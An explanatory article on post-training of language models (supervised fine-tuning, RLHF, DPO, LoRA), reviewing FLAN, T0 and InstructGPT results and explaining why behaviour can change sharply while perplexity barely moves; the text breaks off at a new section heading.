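# Why small amounts of instruction tuning and preference learning change language models so much

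## Base models, fine-tuning and learning from preferences

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the text of web pages, books and other documents, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. Its most common forms are instruction tuning, which trains the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and preference learning, which trains it on judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. Chat assistants are post-trained models, but most of their training happens during pretraining. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and that post-training datasets are smaller and generally narrower.

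### Predicting the next token

At each position in a text, a language model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

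Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with those weights. The loss on a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so it is one bit when the probability is 1/2 and three bits when it is 1/8.

Suppose the model has read "The capital of France" and the document goes on with "is", "Paris" and a full stop. The model gave these tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, so they cost one, three and two bits. That makes six bits over three tokens, an average loss of 2 bits. Perplexity is two to the power of this average, in this case 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. If further training raised "Paris" from 1/8 to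 1/2, the total would fall to four bits and the perplexity to about 2.5. (Many papers take natural logarithms instead, which changes the unit of the loss but leaves the perplexity as it was.)

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of older English text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5. The previous record for a model not trained on that collection was 35.8. This wide margin is less than one bit per prediction (roughly 4.4 bits against 5.2), but small differences in this loss can matter a good deal. Brown and colleagues found that as the loss fell with larger models and more computation, scores rose across a broad range of language tasks.

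### What a base model does with a request

A base model treats a request like any other text, as the opening of a document to continue. In many documents, a request is not followed by an answer. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example to Kahn (2022) in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike compared this to guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page.

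*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, includes examples of the original GPT-3 continuing prompts instead of answering them. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments in French. When asked about the purpose of a variable in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam paper. Both outputs are plausible predictions, because lists of writing assignments and exam papers exist, and a model that has learned to predict documents should give them some probability.

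Before instruction tuning became common, people got around this by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation was the answer they wanted. Brown and colleagues distinguished several settings by the number of worked examples in the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt only describes the task in words. The one-shot setting adds one example, and the few-shot setting adds as many as fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can read at once, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stay fixed in all of these settings, and adapting to a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces one of the prompts. It opens with "Translate English to French:", continues with lines such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>", which makes the French word for cheese the obvious continuation.

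How much the examples help depends on what the model lacks without them. LAMBADA is a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is wanted, so a base model spreads probability over longer continuations that are also good English. When Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank lines and put several solved ones first, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4%. With only one solved line it was 72.5%, below the zero-shot score, and the smallest model they trained did much worse with the examples than without. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. The examples in those prompts answered other questions, so most of the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must have been in the weights already. Brown and colleagues deliberately kept their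 terms neutral on whether a model ever learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from pretraining.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Few-shot prompts are laborious to write and use up room in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights instead, so that a bare request is enough. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, average the model's loss over all the pairs in the dataset. Written out token by token, the quantity to minimise is

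$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i$ is instruction number $i$, $T_i$ is the length of its response in tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of that response, and $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the response's earlier tokens. This is the cross-entropy of pretraining again, apart from the division by length. What differs is the data, and the fact that only the tokens of the response count. The model reads the instruction but training does not reward it for predicting the instruction. Special markers in the text show where the one ends and the other begins.

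Hewitt and colleagues give an intuitive account in which instruction tuning could teach a model two things. The first is to act on the instruction, rather than continue a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. The second is that responses like the ones in the dataset are desirable. FLAN and T0, two early instruction-tuned models, took their pairs of instructions and responses from existing academic datasets. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

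### Preference learning with a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The older way of learning from such comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and people mark the one they prefer.

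A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. In practice it is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r_\phi(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

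$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. Training the reward model means choosing $\phi$ so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$L_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

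$D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that won, $y_l$ is the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average.

In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it was trained on. The objective therefore contains a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

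$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, which this literature calls the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

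$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. If the reference model gives a certain answer one time in eight and the tuned model gives it every time, the divergence is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty, besides the limits of the reward model. Without the penalty, the policy could lose variety and collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

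### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs several networks and a good deal of sampling during training. A badly trained reward model can also greatly affect the outcome, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, notes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a change of variables removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from a known result, that the policy which maximises the penalised objective above has an exact form:

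$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 2.7. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

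$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two language models and the recorded comparisons:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

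This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance that the winner is preferred is 50%. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, that chance rises to 80% (again with $\beta=1$). Each update pushes the winner up and the loser down, and pushes hardest on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. That weighting seems to matter, because in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a version without it could make the model's text degenerate. They tested DPO on models of up to six billion weights and found it at least as good as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogue.

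### Low-rank adapters

Any of these objectives can update all of a model's weights or only a small addition to them. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, so the model uses $W = W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. In GPT-3, where a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, a rank of one replaces about 151 million trainable numbers with about 25,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for the tasks they tried, and in one configuration the file of changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets but trains less efficiently once the data exceed the capacity of the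 added matrices. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a Microsoft Research publication, reports that the two methods leave differently structured weight matrices even when their scores are equal.

### The puzzle

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts InstructGPT's post-training at less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. Later work used much less. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,030 examples and had another language model compare its answers with those of the untuned base model. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Developers now often include instruction data in pretraining, which could make this result less surprising. But the result was similar for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any, with the base model winning 4.7% of comparisons.

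Average loss is a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model's behavior. Post-training does not make a model better at predicting text in general, and it can make it worse. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models tuned with RLHF predict arbitrary text less well than the base models they came from. Loss can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers even on the tuning data. InstructGPT's supervised model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, as measured by loss on held-out examples, yet people preferred its answers after more passes.

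A small amount of post-training data barely changes the average loss, yet it turns a model that continues a list of requests into one that answers them. In 2022, OpenAI's explanation was that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because post-training uses so little computation and data relative to pretraining that it has only a limited ability to teach anything new. This is plausible, but the small amount of computation and data alone doesn't prove it, since a single sentence can state a fact that appears nowhere in the pretraining data.

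## FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT: what was trained and how far it generalised

To find out whether post-training draws on abilities a model already has, researchers can tune it on some tasks and test it on others. If the model improves at a kind of task that its tuning data never contained, the data can't have taught that task directly. In 2021, Google Research ran this experiment with a model called FLAN, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, ran it with a model called T0. OpenAI began offering customers an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021 and published its method and results in 2022.

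### FLAN

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights. They grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. Another cluster, which is important below, is natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

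These academic datasets consist of inputs and labels, with no instructions, so the researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its entries into ordinary requests. A translation example might begin "Please translate this sentence to French", with the French sentence as the response. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. Classification prompts also listed the permitted answers. Without this list, the model might spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", and "no" could score higher only because it has fewer synonyms.

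To test each cluster of datasets, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate copy of the model on data that excluded the whole cluster. This is stricter than excluding only the dataset under test, since a model could learn to do inference on one dataset by training on another. When they tested inference, they also excluded the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to judging whether one follows from the other.

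FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a somewhat larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and beat few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These FLAN results aren't strictly zero-shot, because they use the template that scored best on labelled development examples for each dataset. The comparison also mixes the effect of tuning with differences between the two base models. Comparing FLAN with its own base model, LaMDA-PT, isolates the effect of tuning better. The researchers tested LaMDA-PT with GPT-3's prompts because it handled plain instructions badly. Tuning improved it significantly on most datasets. On sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and turning structured data into text, FLAN, after tuning on other tasks, generally did as well without examples in its prompt as LaMDA-PT did with them, or better.

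The gains were large for inference, question answering and translation, but not for tasks already phrased as unfinished text. Wei and colleagues tried seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), and FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three. They attribute this to instructions being largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence, which pretraining had already prepared the model to do. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that tuning mainly helped the model recognise what it was being asked to do. If tuning had improved commonsense reasoning itself, scores should have risen on these tests too.

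Wei and colleagues also tested how the gains depended on the number of task clusters used in training. They held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a text to consult), and added the other clusters one at a time. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven clusters. The experiment doesn't show which clusters helped most, because they were added in a fixed order. It also doesn't show why adding clusters helped. A wider range of tasks could teach the model more skills that carry over to new ones, or it could better teach the model to act on any instruction.

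In another experiment, the researchers removed the instructions from the training data. They trained some models on bare inputs and outputs ("The dog runs." followed by its French translation) and others on inputs preceded by the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. For the models trained on bare inputs, the gap was partly due to a mismatch, since the test prompts contained instructions and the training data did not. But the models trained with dataset names still fell well short even when the test prompts used dataset names too. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough by itself to produce FLAN's results.

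Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. The two largest improved substantially on held-out tasks, but surprisingly, the models of 8 billion weights and below got worse. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room to also learn how to follow instructions in general, but they did not test this. A shortage of latent ability in small models would explain why they failed to improve, but not, by itself, why they got worse.

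Instruction tuning also made the large model easier to adapt to new tasks. The researchers used prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a short run of artificial input vectors placed before the prompt. With only 32 training examples for a new task, prompt tuning often worked more than 10% better on FLAN than on LaMDA-PT, even though FLAN's tuning data had contained no tasks from the new task's cluster.

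### T0

A popular hypothesis was that base models can perform tasks zero-shot because web text contains many tasks implicitly. In BigScience's *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) suspected that some of these tasks appear explicitly. Many websites simply list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the data one would use to train a model to answer questions. They asked whether deliberately training a much smaller model on many tasks could give it the same ability to handle new ones.

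T0 has 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, it is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. Its base model, Google's T5, learned from a trillion tokens of web text by filling in removed pieces. Filling in pieces is unlike writing an answer, so BigScience used a version of T5 that had been trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction.

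The prompts came from 36 contributors at 24 institutions, who were encouraged to vary their style. By the time of publication they had written 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Sanh and colleagues trained the main T0 model on 39 of these datasets, with about eight prompts each, and held out four types of task entirely: inference, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning a word has in context).

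T0 was tested on 11 datasets from the held-out tasks and scored by its median over all the prompts for each dataset. It matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11. The natural language inference results are the most striking, because T0 outperformed GPT-3 on all of those datasets, where its base model had not. Training with one prompt per dataset was enough to improve substantially on the base model. Raising the average to 5.7 prompts per dataset improved the median on 8 of the 11 test datasets, and adding prompts that altered the original task improved it on 9.

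HellaSwag and Winogrande, the two datasets on which T0 lost to GPT-3, can also be written as unfinished text. When the researchers removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts and had T0 complete the passage, its median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the instructions had caused the lower score. Removing the instructions made no substantial difference on Winogrande.

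The same sensitivity complicates comparisons with GPT-3, for which Brown and colleagues had published one prompt per dataset. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, an inference dataset. It scored 58.8% with the published prompt, below the 63.5% that Brown and colleagues had reported. With the other nine, its median score was about 53%, roughly that of random guessing. It is unclear from this whether GPT-3 was poor at inference or had an ability that nine reasonable phrasings failed to bring out.

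### Why small models gained in one experiment and lost in the other

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed performance on held-out tasks in a model with 8 billion parameters, but Sanh and colleagues found that it helped in one with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues suggest two reasons: T5 was pretrained by filling in gaps, which earlier research had repeatedly found to be more effective, and their prompts were more varied in length and style. For example, one prompt for recognising paraphrases is written as a question from an administrator of the website Quora, who asks whether he can merge two questions. This variety could also explain why extra prompts helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN. Sanh and colleagues left a full investigation to later work.

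The amount of training is another possible explanation. BigScience's training runs totalled 250 billion tokens and 270 hours. The final T0 run took 27 of those hours, which suggests very roughly 25 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as FLAN's. T0's held-out test of inference was also less strict, because its training data included paraphrase recognition, which Wei and colleagues had removed as too similar to inference. Some of T0's gain on inference could therefore come from practice on a similar task. That can't be the whole explanation, because T0 also improved on its base model in the other held-out tasks.

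FLAN's result applies to one family of models and one way of training them. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, it doesn't establish a minimum model size for instruction tuning to work.

### InstructGPT

Most of the tasks used for FLAN and T0 had a correct answer that a computer could check. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Long Ouyang and colleagues, reports that about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to such requests and to rank its models' responses. The contractors also had to write the requests for the first InstructGPT model, because people using the base GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions.

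InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning set contained 12,725 demonstrations, of which 11,295 answered prompts from contractors and 1,430 answered prompts from customers. There were fewer distinct instructions, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several questions and answers, and OpenAI made several training items from it by choosing different worked examples to put in the prompt. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for those answering contractors' prompts and 39 for those answering customers' prompts.

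For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the total lies somewhere between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These overlap a great deal, however. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A ranking of nine responses without ties can carry at most $\log_2 9!$, or about 18.5 bits, which means that all the rankings together hold less than 80 kilobytes of information. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,144 customer prompts, with no human answers or rankings attached. (What the rankings add to the demonstrations is the subject of a later section.)

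Contractors preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with a prefix, a set of examples placed before the request to make the model behave as if it were following instructions. Two of them spent an hour each looking for prefixes, and they used the best one they found. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The prefix changed no weights, so the part of the gap that it closed must have come from abilities GPT-3 already had. Supervised fine-tuning did better than the prefix, and reinforcement learning did better still. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used for training, and contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

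Contractors even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. It would be a mistake to infer that the small model was more capable. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports a test in which a model had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Approximate number of weights | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
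|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Accuracy on this task depended heavily on model size and very little on tuning. Someone who asks for a story will prefer a modest one to a list of similar requests, whatever else the model that produced the list can do. The contractors' preference shows how much GPT-3 lost by not attempting the task, but it doesn't show how well each model does on a task that both attempt.

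Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, using approximately a million examples from each. The resulting models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix, but worse than the model tuned on some 13,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT beat them in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that academic datasets contain too much classification and question answering, and too little variety of the kind that real users bring. A million examples of the wrong sort were worth less than 13,000 that resembled what people would ask. (The contractors who judged the results worked to the same standards as those who wrote the demonstrations, which must have helped.)

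InstructGPT followed some kinds of instructions that its tuning data hardly contained. About 96% or more of the data was in English and very little concerned code, yet the model could reliably answer questions about code and could often follow instructions in other languages. The paper's examples include the French story about a frog and the question about a variable, both mentioned earlier. GPT-3 could also do such things with careful prompting, and without it still answered the variable question about half the time. This supports the idea that the demonstrations taught InstructGPT something general about responding to instructions, while its knowledge of French and programming came from pretraining. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers picked the prompts by hand and did not measure these behaviours systematically. InstructGPT also often replied in English to instructions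 in another language, and its answer about the variable was not quite right.

Tuning changed more than whether the model attempted the task. When it had to work only from a text in the prompt, as in summarising, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. This improvement required no new knowledge, since the prompt contained everything the model needed. People also liked InstructGPT's answers much more, though its benchmark scores did not generally rise. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension tests and French-to-English translation, an effect the researchers call an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, but their final model still scored below GPT-3 on some of the tests.

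### In what sense the tuning sets were small

The three projects used very different amounts of data, and "small" means something different for each.

| | FLAN | T0 | InstructGPT (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 137 billion | 11 billion | 175 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 2.49 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 300 billion |
| Tuning data | up to 62 datasets, at most 30,000 examples each | 39 datasets | 12,725 demonstrations, 33,207 ranked prompts |
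| Tuning tokens | 246 million | very roughly 25 billion | about 0.55 million in the demonstrations |
| Tuning tokens as a share of pretraining | 0.01% | about 2% | 0.0002% |

FLAN trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, which is one token for every 10,000 in pretraining. The share looks much larger when measured in steps, which Wei and colleagues put at less than 2%, presumably because each pretraining step covered far more text. Each example was limited to 1,280 tokens (1,024 for the input and 256 for the response), so the run must have used at least roughly 190,000 examples, counting repeats.

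T0's tuning was much heavier. It took about 2.6% as much machine time as pretraining T5, which had run for 528 hours on hardware twice the size, and the estimate from tokens gives a similar share. T0 is therefore weak evidence that a tiny amount of data is enough. It is interesting for how far the training carried over to other tasks.

InstructGPT had by far the smallest dataset of the three. Its training demonstrations come to around 550,000 tokens (their number times their average length), or about two for every million that GPT-3 was trained on in pretraining. The model went through the demonstrations 16 times. The prompts add several million more tokens, but the model isn't trained to write those.

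The ratio is less extreme for computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, about 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at $10^{15}$ operations per second.) Nearly all of the post-training computation went into reinforcement learning, where the model learns from text it generated and from pretraining text the researchers mixed in. Judging by computation would therefore greatly overestimate how much new material people wrote for post-training.

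All three sets were small beside pretraining, but even InstructGPT's contained more than ten thousand demonstrations. Later researchers tried a thousand and fewer.

### What "unlocks" claims

In the January 2022 announcement quoted at the end of the previous section, OpenAI said the capabilities that tuning unlocks "were difficult to elicit through prompt engineering alone". This implies that prompts could elicit them, but only some of the time.

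The results with the prefix fit this well, and so does the fact that GPT-3 answered the question about code on about half of its attempts. In a LessWrong reply to *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (rpglover64, 2023), the user Jozdien similarly argued that base GPT-3 can already follow instructions. Jozdien showed it doing so after a simple prompt, although after a few lines it began to repeat itself and invent new questions. One demonstration proves little about how general the ability is, but it does illustrate how a model can have an ability and still be a poor assistant, because it doesn't use the ability consistently or stop when the answer is complete.

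Natural language inference is harder to explain as elicitation of an existing ability, because there was little sign of that ability before tuning. T0's base model did poorly at it, and GPT-3 scored close to chance with most prompts. Sanh and colleagues point out that most people can judge whether one sentence follows from another without any training in the task, and a model trained on a trillion tokens may likewise have had the ability before tuning. But practice at answering questions and recognising paraphrases could also have taught the model a skill it lacked. Sanh and colleagues say they are agnostic about why training on prompts generalises as it does. Testing on held-out tasks can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that the model will improve at tasks it was never tuned on.

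## Why behaviour can change when perplexity barely moves

Average loss hardly changes when a model goes from continuing requests to answering them, largely because the average covers a great many tokens and only a few of them determine what kind of text the model will produce.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model reads a request and gives the token that would open an answer a probability of 0.01. After tuning, the model gives the same token a probability of 0.99. Its loss on that token falls from 6.64 bits to 0.01 bits, a difference of about 6.6 bits. Suppose also that the answer is 500 tokens long, and that both models predict the other 499 tokens equally well once the answer has begun. The average loss over the reply then falls by

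$$\frac{1}{500}\log_2\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx\frac{6.63}{500}\approx 0.013\ \text{bits per token}$$

Suppose tuning raises the probability of one token in a 500-token reply from 0.01 to 0.99 and leaves the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The tuned model is then 99 times as likely to produce that reply, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But perplexity on the reply falls by less than 1%, for example from 8 to 7.93, because it depends on the average log probability over all 500 tokens.

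Researchers usually measure perplexity on ordinary documents, where replies to requests are uncommon. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by format, and its categories include question-and-answer forums and pages of frequently asked questions. The most common formats are different ones. In the web corpus described in *FLUX* (2026), knowledge articles, tutorials and product pages each make up between 14% and 15%. In the corpus of *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), tutorials, nonfiction, knowledge articles and personal blogs together make up 57%. Assume, purely for illustration, that replies like the one above account for 1% of all tokens in a corpus. The fall in loss is then a hundred times smaller again:

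| Text over which the loss is averaged | Fall in loss (bits per token) | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The first token of the answer | 6.63 | 100 → 1.01 |
| The whole 500-token answer | 0.013 | 8 → 7.93 |
| A corpus in which such answers are 1% of tokens | 0.00013 | 8 → 7.9993 |

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a paper mainly about how to count the bits a model absorbs from its tuning data, state this dilution as a general result. They divide the possible inputs into $K$ types that don't overlap. Type $j$ makes up a share $\pi_j$ of the inputs, and the model's expected loss on it is $L_j$, so the expected loss over all inputs is

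$$L(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j L_j(\theta)$$

Now suppose that training teaches the model a rule that lowers the loss on one type by $\Delta$ bits and changes nothing else. The terms for all the other types cancel, leaving

$$L(\theta_0)-L(\theta^*)=\pi_j\,\Delta$$

where $\theta_0$ is the weights before training and $\theta^*$ the weights after it. A rule worth 10 bits on one input in a thousand improves the expected loss by only 0.01 bits. If every test input is a request, $\pi_j$ is 1 and the whole improvement is visible. The same tuning can therefore look negligible on a corpus of web pages and very large when people compare the answers.

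Average loss can also exaggerate what a model has learned. Donoway and colleagues describe a task in which the model must write "The answer is X". The loss drops quickly as the model learns the wording, even if it hasn't become any better at finding X. To measure ability, they recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

The formula assumes that training doesn't change predictions on other inputs, but real tuning does. Answering may even be the wrong prediction for web text. If only 1% of such requests on the web come before an answer, the base model's 0.01 was correct, and a model that assigns 0.99 to an answer does worse by about 6.5 bits per request on average. Averaging over a corpus hides this loss as well as it hides a gain. The size and direction of a change in perplexity are therefore weak evidence of whether the model now answers requests.

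Li and colleagues compared RLHF-tuned models with their base models on nine collections of text. The tuned models predicted the text less well, even on instruction and chat data, and remained worse after both kinds of model were trained further on the same collections. The tuned models' probabilities were much more concentrated on their own output, where they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues found no such gap on human-written text, which perplexity tests normally use.

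### How one token changes the rest of a reply

When researchers compute the loss on a document, the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it. A bad prediction adds to the loss at that token, but the next prediction still starts from the correct text. When the model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If its reply to a request opens with another request, the most plausible continuation is more requests.

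*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing a single token with another probable one can greatly change the text that follows. For example, the choice between "hotel" and "spaceship" can determine what a passage is about. Most replacements should change the wording but not the outcome.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, can magnify a small difference further. Suppose the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.49 and the first token of another request has 0.51. If tuning swaps these probabilities, the loss on the answer's first token falls by only 0.06 bits, but the model switches from always writing another request to always writing an answer. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, answers would become only two percentage points more common.

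*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left the birthday host out of its calculation. When the researchers weakened the model's tendency to favour frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and reached the correct answer. In this and two similar cases, the unmodified model had already ranked the better token second or third. The researchers chose these three cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a single token makes such a difference.

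### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

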